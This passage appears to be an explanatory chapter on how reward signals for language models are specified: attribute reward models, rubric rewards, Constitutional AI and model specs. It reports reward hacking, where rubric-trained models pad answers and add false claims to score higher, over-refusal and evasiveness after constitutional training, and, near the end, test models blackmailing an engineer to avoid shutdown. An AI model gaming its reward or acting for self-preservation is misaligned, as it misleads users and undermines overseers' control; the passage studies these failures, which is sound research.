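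The most promising solution is to gather separate evidence about what the person believes. This differs from asking people to teach the machine a missing feature, because here the machine already has the feature and has to find out whether the person was using it. After only the first two mornings, the standard learner would assign a 99.7% probability to Alice preferring the restaurant. If it asked her whether she knew the building was unlocked, and she said no, the probability would return to 50%, because those two mornings would then give no evidence of which she prefers.

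## Named attributes and rubrics as the basis of reward

If a rater says only which of two responses she prefers, the learning system has to infer which qualities influenced her choice. Language-model developers can also ask raters about particular qualities, such as whether a response is helpful, correct or too long, and then decide how much each should count.

### Scoring named attributes

ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, works this way. It predicts ratings for 19 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small second network reads the prompt x and produces a weight for each one:

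r(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉(x, y)

Here y is the response, each rᵢ is the score for one attribute, and the weights gᵢ are positive and add up to 1. ArmoRM learns the scores from ratings and the weights from comparisons, so it can emphasise safety for a question about poisons and correctness for a question about algebra. But no choice of weights can penalise a response for being condescending if none of the 19 attributes measures condescension.

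Raters also tend to give longer responses higher marks for other qualities, so a helpfulness score partly measures length. ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, chosen so that the results no longer correlate with verbosity. This is a reasonable way to correct a mismeasured feature, but it is imprecise, because some questions need long answers and the subtraction removes credit for that useful length along with the bias.

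ArmoRM's reward may not closely follow the qualities its attributes name. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for inspecting reward models. It looks for directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to six concepts, such as hedging and helpfulness, and measures how closely each direction lines up with the reward. The largest alignment in ArmoRM was 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.34 in another reward model, Skywork. This is only weak evidence against named attributes, because ArmoRM's weights change from prompt to prompt and a single direction may not capture that. The directions are also uncertain. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes an experiment in which two language models wrote examples of the same six concepts from identical prompts, and the resulting directions differed. Concept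 bottleneck reward models, which *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) lists among the work most closely related to its own, also predict rewards through concepts that people can read.

### Finding attributes without naming them first

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) learns attributes from comparisons between responses instead of listing them in advance. It turns each response into a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtracts one embedding in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder then represents each difference as a combination of about four features from a dictionary of 32.

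A language model reads pairs where a feature is strong and describes the feature in a few words, such as "uses emojis". A second model labels new pairs using only the description, and the researchers discard any feature whose values don't correlate with those labels. A logistic regression then estimates how much each remaining feature changes the chance that people choose a response, holding length constant.

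The steps before the regression don't use people's choices. They identify which preferences a dataset can *measure*, meaning the ways in which its paired responses differ. The regression then estimates which preferences people *express*. If the two responses in each pair always reflect the same values, whether secular or traditional, no number of labels will reveal which values the annotators prefer.

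How responses differ depends heavily on where they come from, as the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets show. For both, annotators were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's come from a single model asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differ in content, such as whether they discuss the environment. A developer can check how responses differ before paying for labels.

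Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. These are some of the preferences they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in how often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
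| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |

On average, the features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement possible with the full embeddings. This suggests that roughly three-fifths of the shortfall comes from information missing from the embeddings, and the rest from information in the embeddings that 32 features can't capture. Some annotators also explained their choices in writing. At least one of a pair's active features matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But the list has known gaps. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness.

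The result for sustainability shows how a discovered feature can mislead. Three-quarters of the Community Alignment annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The feature doesn't distinguish relevant mentions of the topic from irrelevant ones, and a reward model that learned the same association might penalise both. The method computes its features from the responses alone. Adding the prompts didn't improve its predictions, as one would expect if the data contain few questions for which sustainability matters.

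Developers can act on a feature once it has a name. LMArena users often chose responses that complied with toxic requests over responses that refused. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no significant change in the model's other scores. Reversing those labels was a value judgement that overruled the annotators, and the researchers had to make it themselves because the method could not.

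Named features also let designers personalise some weights and keep others the same for everyone. An estimated 18% of Community Alignment annotators, unlike the majority, prefer paragraphs to lists. Learning each person's weight for that one feature improved predictions slightly, without also teaching the system to tell people what they want to hear about politics.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) also audits preference data concept by concept, and goes further in changing what a model learns. It treats the reward as a compressed mixture of signals about many concepts. A developer can weaken or strengthen one of these signals by filtering the data, steering the model's activations or reshaping the reward. The reshaped reward multiplies separate classifiers for each concept, which assumes that the concepts are nearly independent. If detailed answers also tend to be long, suppressing length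 will suppress some detail too. The paper proposes to model such dependencies, for instance by subtracting from a narrow concept whatever a broader one already explains. A related project, Wedgwood's *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), looks for the concepts behind the preferences of AI judges, whose verdicts determine the reward in most rubric-based training.

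### Rubrics as reward

An attribute such as helpfulness applies to every response, but a rubric can list what a good answer to one particular question should contain. A language model called the *verifier* checks each criterion k and returns gₖ = 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. Desirable criteria have positive weights wₖ and undesirable ones have negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the reward as a weighted sum:

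R = [ Σ wₖ gₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ| (1 − gₖ) (over negative weights) ] / Σ |wₖ|

Suppose a parent writes that her baby has a fever, and the rubric has five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends fluids | 2 | No | Yes |
| Includes a disclaimer | 1 | No | Yes |
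| Recommends aspirin | −5 | No | No |

Each response earns 10 of the 15 available points, for a reward of 0.67. Response A gives the most important advice, while B omits it but earns the same number of points by giving three minor pieces of advice. If B also made a false claim about antibiotics, its reward would stay the same, because no criterion mentions antibiotics.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a problem of compression. An evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score lets a model learn whichever is easier to produce. Rubrics are supposed to compress less than a single overall score, but their quality depends entirely on the list of criteria. In RubricHub, a widely used dataset, language models write both the criteria and the weights, so there is no second stage in which people's choices could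 correct a poor list.

### When the verifier is wrong, and when the rubric is

A rubric score can rise without any improvement in the responses if the verifier gives credit for criteria that the responses don't meet. The criteria are then mismeasured features. The score can also rise while the responses get worse if the rubric omits something important, which is then a missing feature. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two causes.

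The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter language model, trained on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided reference judgements but had no part in the training. On responses from the untrained model, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

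To isolate verifier errors, the researchers had the panel grade the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated what share the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

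The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both verifiers. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some of them. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the response only implied or left unsupported. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim.

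Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its context, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the panel's scores improved and stopped narrowing at about the time the scores peaked. But the gap measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

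To find that out, the panel compared responses from the trained and untrained models, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had changed their scores for individual qualities as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7:

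| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The same panel gave both sets of verdicts, so weaker judges in one set can't explain the reversal. Across the four runs, replacing the weak verifier with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The trained science model still won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

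Mahmoud and colleagues suggest an explanation based on what rubrics tend to reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. This imbalance is hard to avoid because experts can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could be misleading or tedious. During training, the share of criteria of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and contained more incorrect claims. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, in which a system sacrifices whatever its reward omits.

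The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They did not rebalance the rubrics to see whether quality recovered, and they trained each configuration only once. The rubric-free judges are also language models, whose preferences can vary a great deal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a later study of the same reversal, had two judges compare trained and untrained models without a rubric. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine, but in science one judge preferred the untrained model 90% of the time and the other 1%. The medical result therefore deserves more confidence than the scientific one.

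### Is the list at fault, or the sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. It argues that much of the harm comes from combining the criteria in a weighted sum, which lets a response make up for missing the crucial point with several easy ones, as response B did.

The study trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways. *Coverage* is how well its answers met detailed rubrics for each question, of the kind used in training. *Appropriateness* is how well they met physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers then changed one part of the reward at a time:

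| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the grouped version, a response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. For the baby with a fever, urgent care and the ban on aspirin could form one group worth 10 points, and the three minor criteria another worth 5. Response A would still score 0.67, but B would fall to 0.33. ProRubric, the paper's own method, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a *failure clause*, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points whatever else the response contains.

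These results show that adding up the criterion scores is part of the problem. The checklist itself may also be at fault, because even the best reward in the table recovers less than two-fifths of the lost appropriateness. Some of that recovery may not come from the change in aggregation. Even with the same checklist, a judge that gives one overall score can take account of faults the checklist doesn't mention. And in science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

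A test on the untrained model's answers shows more clearly what each change can do. The researchers edited answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how many points the reward moved. For comparison, a harmless paraphrase moved each reward by about one point.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
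| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |

Grouping removed the reward for name-dropping, which exploits existing criteria. It did little about the needless test, because no criterion prohibited unnecessary tests. The larger penalty appeared only when the researchers added failure clauses, which are in effect new criteria.

### Repairs that keep the same criteria

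*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric's wording but removes a random part of it at each training step. It scores all responses to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a list, then earns points only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways earns points whichever criteria remain.

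They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and had a stronger judge score it on separate benchmarks. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The best scores reached during training rose much less, so dropout mainly slows the later decline. At 60% dropout, the medical score fell slightly below the baseline, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

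Duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further. But two responses that meet the same criteria get the same score under every subset, so no amount of dropout would penalize the false claim about antibiotics.

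Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, revise the rubric during training, but mostly to fix its measurements. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8% of the time. One response, for example, earned credit for asking where a patient lived, although it had only said that guidelines differ between regions.

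For each criterion, their method scores whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports its claims, then counts only the lowest of the three scores. Between stages of training, a language model also rewrites vague criteria, so that "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A reviewing step rejects any revision that changes the original requirement, and the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained keeps failing. These steps cannot add a requirement that is missing from the original rubric.

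MetaRubric does penalise some unlisted faults, by limiting the total reward according to how well the evidence supports the whole response and lowering it further for irrelevant, incoherent or padded text. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored 13.0 for accuracy on a hard medical benchmark, compared with 10.6 after ordinary rubric training. Training again from the start with the finished rubric alone gave 9.0, so better wording doesn't explain the gain by itself. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration once, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

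### Repairs that reach unlisted faults

A rubric score resembles what search engineers call recall, the share of the wanted items that a system finds. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add the other half of the usual pair. Their method, FORK, splits a response into sentences and asks whether each one is both necessary and factually correct. *Precision* is the share of sentences that pass. The reward combines the two with a weighted harmonic mean:

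reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, a response with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, compared with 0.5 under a plain average. Padding an answer to meet more criteria therefore stops raising the score once it lowers precision too far.

The study also tried several simpler repairs. A separate judge, GPT-5.4, compared each trained medical model with the untrained one without using the rubric:

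| Reward | Rubric coverage | Wins against the untrained model | Length relative to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 3.1% | 3.8 times |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 times |
| More weight on criteria about unwanted content | 36.4% | 8.5% | 3.7 times |
| New criteria added throughout training | 38.7% | 10.6% | 3.6 times |
| A judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 times |
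| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 68.0% | 1.5 times |

The two general criteria required what FORK measures, that everything in the response be necessary and factually correct. Adding them to the sum had almost no effect, so naming a missing criterion isn't enough to repair a rubric. Each new item gets a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole response and is only one of many items in the sum. FORK checks every sentence, and a poor result lowers the entire reward. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with a plain average, precision stayed high but coverage fell. Much of the improvement in precision therefore probably comes from checking each sentence and giving the result as much influence as the rubric.

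FORK would catch the false claim about antibiotics even if nobody had anticipated it, which neither dropout nor grouping can do. But it covers only falsehood and padding. It may even worsen the effect of some omissions from the rubric, because it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. If the rubric for the feverish baby omitted rashes, a correct warning about them would count as unnecessary and lower the precision.

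The most direct way to deal with a missing criterion is to look for it before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one AI agent write a response that gets full marks despite a serious defect, and another confirm that the defect is real. In the paper's simplest example, the rubric asks for the capital of France, and the response says that it is Paris, in Asia. A third agent then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are still intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row produce no accepted change.

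The resulting rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Without the search for high-scoring bad responses, accuracy fell to 72.8%. Models trained on the finished rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

This method can tighten vague criteria and add ones that nobody wrote down. But it finds only defects that its agents can detect, and in the main experiments the same language model wrote the rubrics, constructed the attacks and judged the defects. If that model doesn't detect that an answer would needlessly frighten a new parent, the rubric can pass every round without a criterion covering this.

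## Written principles and constitutions

A constitution has to cover every conversation, so its principles are broader than the criteria in a rubric for one question. A principle might be to choose the less harmful of two responses, with no list of what makes a response harmful. The language model that applies the principle uses the concept of harm it learned in training. This keeps the constitution short, but it means that part of the first stage happens inside the model, where the people who wrote the constitution can't easily inspect it.

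### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without asking people to label harmful responses. They started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which would comply with many harmful requests, and then took these steps:

1. They wrote 16 principles for criticising responses and another 16 for comparing them.
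2. They gave the assistant 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They then drew a principle at random, asked the assistant to criticise its own answer under that principle, and asked it to rewrite the answer. They did this four times for each prompt.
3. They fine-tuned a language model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each prompt. A separate language model, the *feedback model*, judged which was better under another randomly drawn principle.
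5. They trained a preference model, which is a kind of reward model, on these AI judgements together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.
6. They trained the fine-tuned model further to earn a high score from the preference model.

In one example, the assistant recommends an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It then critiques its own answer, identifying an invasion of privacy, and revises it to advise against the hacking.

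Writing the principles belongs to the first stage, and fitting the preference model belongs to the second. The feedback model comes between them, because its outputs determine what "harmful" covers in each case. Bai and colleagues describe the preference model as a distillation of a language model's interpretations of the principles. If those interpretations differ from what people mean by the words, the training data contains no human judgements of harm to correct them.

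The list also sets implicit weights. Suppose that four of the 16 principles favour response A, twelve favour response B, and the feedback model applies each one with certainty. B then wins 75% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives B a reward about 1.1 higher than A's. If the drafters add eight rewordings of the four principles that favour A, the two responses get equal rewards, even though the drafters' views haven't changed.

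Many of the original principles were close to rewordings of each other, and most addressed harm in a general way. Varying the number of principles used for revisions had no significant effect on harmlessness scores. This suggests that most of the principles referred to one broad concept of harm that the model already had. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

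Revision could also remove relevant information. In one case, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first three revisions say that theft is illegal and suggest food banks. The fourth critique says that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing suggested that the user was a child. The fourth revision still suggests food banks but no longer says that theft is illegal. On average, harmlessness scores rose with each revision while helpfulness scores fell. The later training used human comparisons of helpfulness to limit this loss.

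Crowdworkers judged the final Constitutional AI models more harmless than models trained on human feedback. But the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless. The human feedback came from an earlier project whose raters had simply picked the more harmless response, which rewarded replies like "I can't answer that". This difference in instructions gave Constitutional AI some advantage.

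With too much training, the new models became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and overreactive responses, which seemed to help. This is the usual way to repair a missing feature, and it depended on somebody noticing the problem.

### Many specific principles or one general one?

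If the model supplies so much of the meaning, a single broad principle might be enough. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared two constitutions. The specific one had four principles for each of five problems, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. The general one had nine ways of asking which response was better for humanity. In the most controlled comparison, two preference models learned from the same questions and pairs of responses, so only the principles used to judge the responses differed.

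The general principle worked nearly as well for detecting several of the problems, even though it didn't mention them. It worked worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity. There, the feedback model preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the connection between an AI's self-identity and the good of humanity is less obvious than for the other problems. The feedback model had to infer from the general principle that this distinction mattered, whereas a specific principle stated it outright.

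The general principles seemed to work only with a preference model of 175 billion parameters. Average performance jumped between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, although models of every size were trained on the same data. A similar jump occurred with the specific principles. So a model may fail to recognise a distinction even when it's trained on a written description of it.

At the largest model size, a preference model trained with the general principles on a wider range of questions was also better than one trained on human feedback at identifying responses that crowdworkers considered harmful. This is good evidence that a broad principle can cover many concerns that nobody listed.

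Training on written principles can also have effects that aren't called for in the principles. Assistants trained with the general principles stopped expressing opinions on almost everything, which some developers would welcome. When asked whether they would say that their country should welcome immigrants, they replied that an AI system shouldn't take positions on such issues. Without human data on helpfulness, one assistant also became evasive after about 250 steps of training.

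Kundu and colleagues call it "a potentially huge problem" that the method leaves AI systems to interpret "good for humanity". They expect the interpretation to vary with the culture, language and era of the text the model learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares alignment with legal reasoning, adds that the resulting bias is hard to detect before deployment. In the terms used for the coffee robot, the general principle replaces the risk of a missing feature with the risk of a mismatched concept.

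### Stress-testing a specification

AI companies now publish longer documents, often called *model specifications* or model specs, that describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find problems in these documents. They reasoned that if a specification is unclear, models trained on it will resolve the uncertainty differently.

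The researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. In one request, a manager with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Other versions of each request came from a user who already favoured one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

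Twelve models from four companies answered them. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote descriptions of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and matched each response to one of them. The disagreement score is

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation across models. A score of 1.5 or more counted as high, which requires at least two models to differ by three points or more.

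Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification, the only detailed one publicly available at the time. Three language models acted as judges, and the majority decided whether a response complied. The most informative cases are those where all five models fail, because if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them.

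| Scenarios | All five models fail |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 5.1% |
| Lowest range of disagreement among the OpenAI models | 0.7% |
| Highest range of disagreement among the OpenAI models | 9.7% |

Universal failure was about 5 to 13 times as common where the OpenAI models disagreed, depending on the comparison. These figures count responses the judges called ambiguous as well as clear violations.

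The judges often disagreed. Any two of them reached the same verdict on 68% to 77% of responses, and their overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When one judge's objection was enough to fail a response, the rate of universal failure in the highest range rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. The pattern is convincing, but 9.7% is not a precise measure of how often the specification fails.

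The examples are more useful than the rates because they show different kinds of first-stage problem. In some examples, principles conflict. Under one principle, models should assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information. When a request has both legitimate and harmful uses, every answer may violate one of these principles, and the specification doesn't settle how to trade them off.

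Others were ambiguities, which resemble mismatched concepts. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that would prepare the children for college but leave out evolution and climate change. Two judges who had read the same wording about factual accuracy disagreed about a response. One approved it because everything in it was true, while the other objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate.

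The wording could also be too coarse. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested legal ways to stay safe. All the responses were judged compliant with the specification, although those with suggestions were clearly more helpful. This is a merged distinction, because one verdict covers two kinds of response that people would value differently.

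The method can find a concern that the specification omits, but only if the list of values includes it or some of the models act on it. Any modern example of a concern it would miss is bound to be artificial, since a concern that is easy to name is probably on the list already. But models trained only on medical writing from a time when doctors rarely asked patients for consent might all recommend treating a patient without asking. Judges trained on the same writing would approve, and the disagreement score would be zero.

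A milder version of this problem appeared in the study. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present any point of view on request. The models disagreed little, so the researchers found this case only by checking compliance directly, which worked because the specification contained a relevant principle.

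### Recovering principles from choices

A developer who already has people's choices can try to work backwards from them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025), Findeis and colleagues treat this as a compression problem. They look for a list of at most n principles that best enables a language model to reproduce the original choices:

find c to maximise agreement(model's choices under c, people's choices), with |c| ≤ n

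Agreement is the percentage of comparisons on which the two match. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a language model reads some of the comparisons and proposes principles that would explain them. The algorithm groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests those on the data and discards the weak ones. One intended use is to find biases in the annotators' choices before anyone trains a model on them.

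*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) argues that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule. Suppose a list contains accuracy, brevity and friendliness, and response B is more accurate while response A is shorter and friendlier. A majority vote picks A. A rule that follows the most reliable principle might pick B. A language model that reads the whole list could pick either, for reasons the list doesn't specify.

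They tested this on three datasets with six language models, using lists of 30 principles. They also tried a refinement that discards principles which rarely apply or often fail, and rewrites borderline ones using examples of where they succeed and fail. The averages on new comparisons were:

| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model predicts people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
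| Majority vote predicts people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The two methods agree with each other | 73.4% | 78.4% |

Guessing would predict 50% of choices correctly. With the original principles, replacing the language model with a simple vote removes about a quarter of the improvement over guessing. The model may have been combining the principles more sensibly, or using criteria that weren't on the list. To the extent that it used other criteria, the list explains less of the data than the model's accuracy suggests. Refining the principles nearly closes the gap, so a rule that people can inspect predicts almost as well as the model. The two methods still give different answers on more than a fifth of comparisons.

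A readable rule can also fit poorly. A decision tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among 29 yes-or-no principles needs at least 16,384 (2¹⁴) endpoints, while one that checks the principles in a fixed order needs only 59. Researchers keep trees small so that people can read them, and small trees favour a few dominant principles over many weak ones. With the original principles, decision trees predicted only 58.0% of choices.

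Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both rated an original principle as relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time. A single model gave the same answer on 81% of repeated attempts, so noise explains only part of the disagreement between models. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73%.

Models also found different principles in the same data, and lists with quite different contents could predict people's choices about equally well. This is expected when features are correlated, as accuracy and length may be. However, models trained on different lists could behave very differently.

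### Asking people which principles they endorse

Developers could also ask people directly. Zhang and colleagues describe Collective Constitutional AI, which drew on the views of 1,002 members of the public and found that different groups prioritised conflicting values. Another difficulty is that people's endorsement of an abstract principle can depend on how it is framed.

Many people would agree that an assistant should respect users' choices about their own health, and many of the same people would agree that it should protect users from decisions that endanger them. These principles recommend different responses to a man who wants to stop taking his blood pressure tablets, so the organisers of a vote could affect what he hears by choosing which principle to put to voters. High approval for either would reveal little about what voters want in his case.

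But people's choices in particular cases are not always a better guide than their principles. Probably few of the LMArena users who favoured compliance with toxic requests would endorse it as a general policy. A sensible procedure would use both kinds of evidence and consult the voters again when their principles conflict with their judgements of cases.

Framing also affects how models respond to principles. *C3AI* (2025) classified 185 principles by whether their wording was positive or negative and whether they described a trait or a behaviour. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, these choices significantly affected how well alignment worked, with opposite patterns for base and fine-tuned models. This evidence concerns models rather than voters, but it means that even a principle everyone endorses can have different effects depending on its wording.

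*C3AI* also used statistics to choose the most informative principles. It kept 15 of 58 principles that Anthropic had used, based on 300 conversations about harmlessness. This method can remove redundant principles so that one concern isn't counted several times, but it can only select from principles somebody has already written. A principle that matters in rare situations may also look uninformative in a sample of 300 conversations.

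### From lists to reasons

In 2026 the companies put more emphasis on explaining their principles. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude that January gives reasons for much of its guidance, and it generally uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary senses instead of defining them.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new version has five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also adds guidance on using context to understand what people want, and drops much of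 the detailed guidance on style.

OpenAI uses a chain of command to determine whose instructions its models should prioritize. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it treats benefiting humanity as the company's purpose, not as a goal for its models to pursue on their own. Unlike Kundu and colleagues' general constitution, this approach avoids relying on a model's idea of what is good for humanity. But a model still has to interpret "care" and "human agency" when its instructions don't settle what to do.

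In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This matters for the first stage because an example helps fix a word's meaning only if a reasonable reader might have got the answer wrong.

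### Does training on reasons work?

The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Earlier tests placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could protect themselves or their goals by acting badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models sometimes did. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats and included little autonomous action or tool use.

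The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests:

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
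| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

For training, the researchers kept only the transcripts where the AI did the right thing in the dilemma. To get more ethical reasoning, they gave the model extra instructions about honesty, uncertainty and respect for rules while it wrote its responses, then deleted the instructions before training. This reasoning was in the explanation visible to the user, because the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning.

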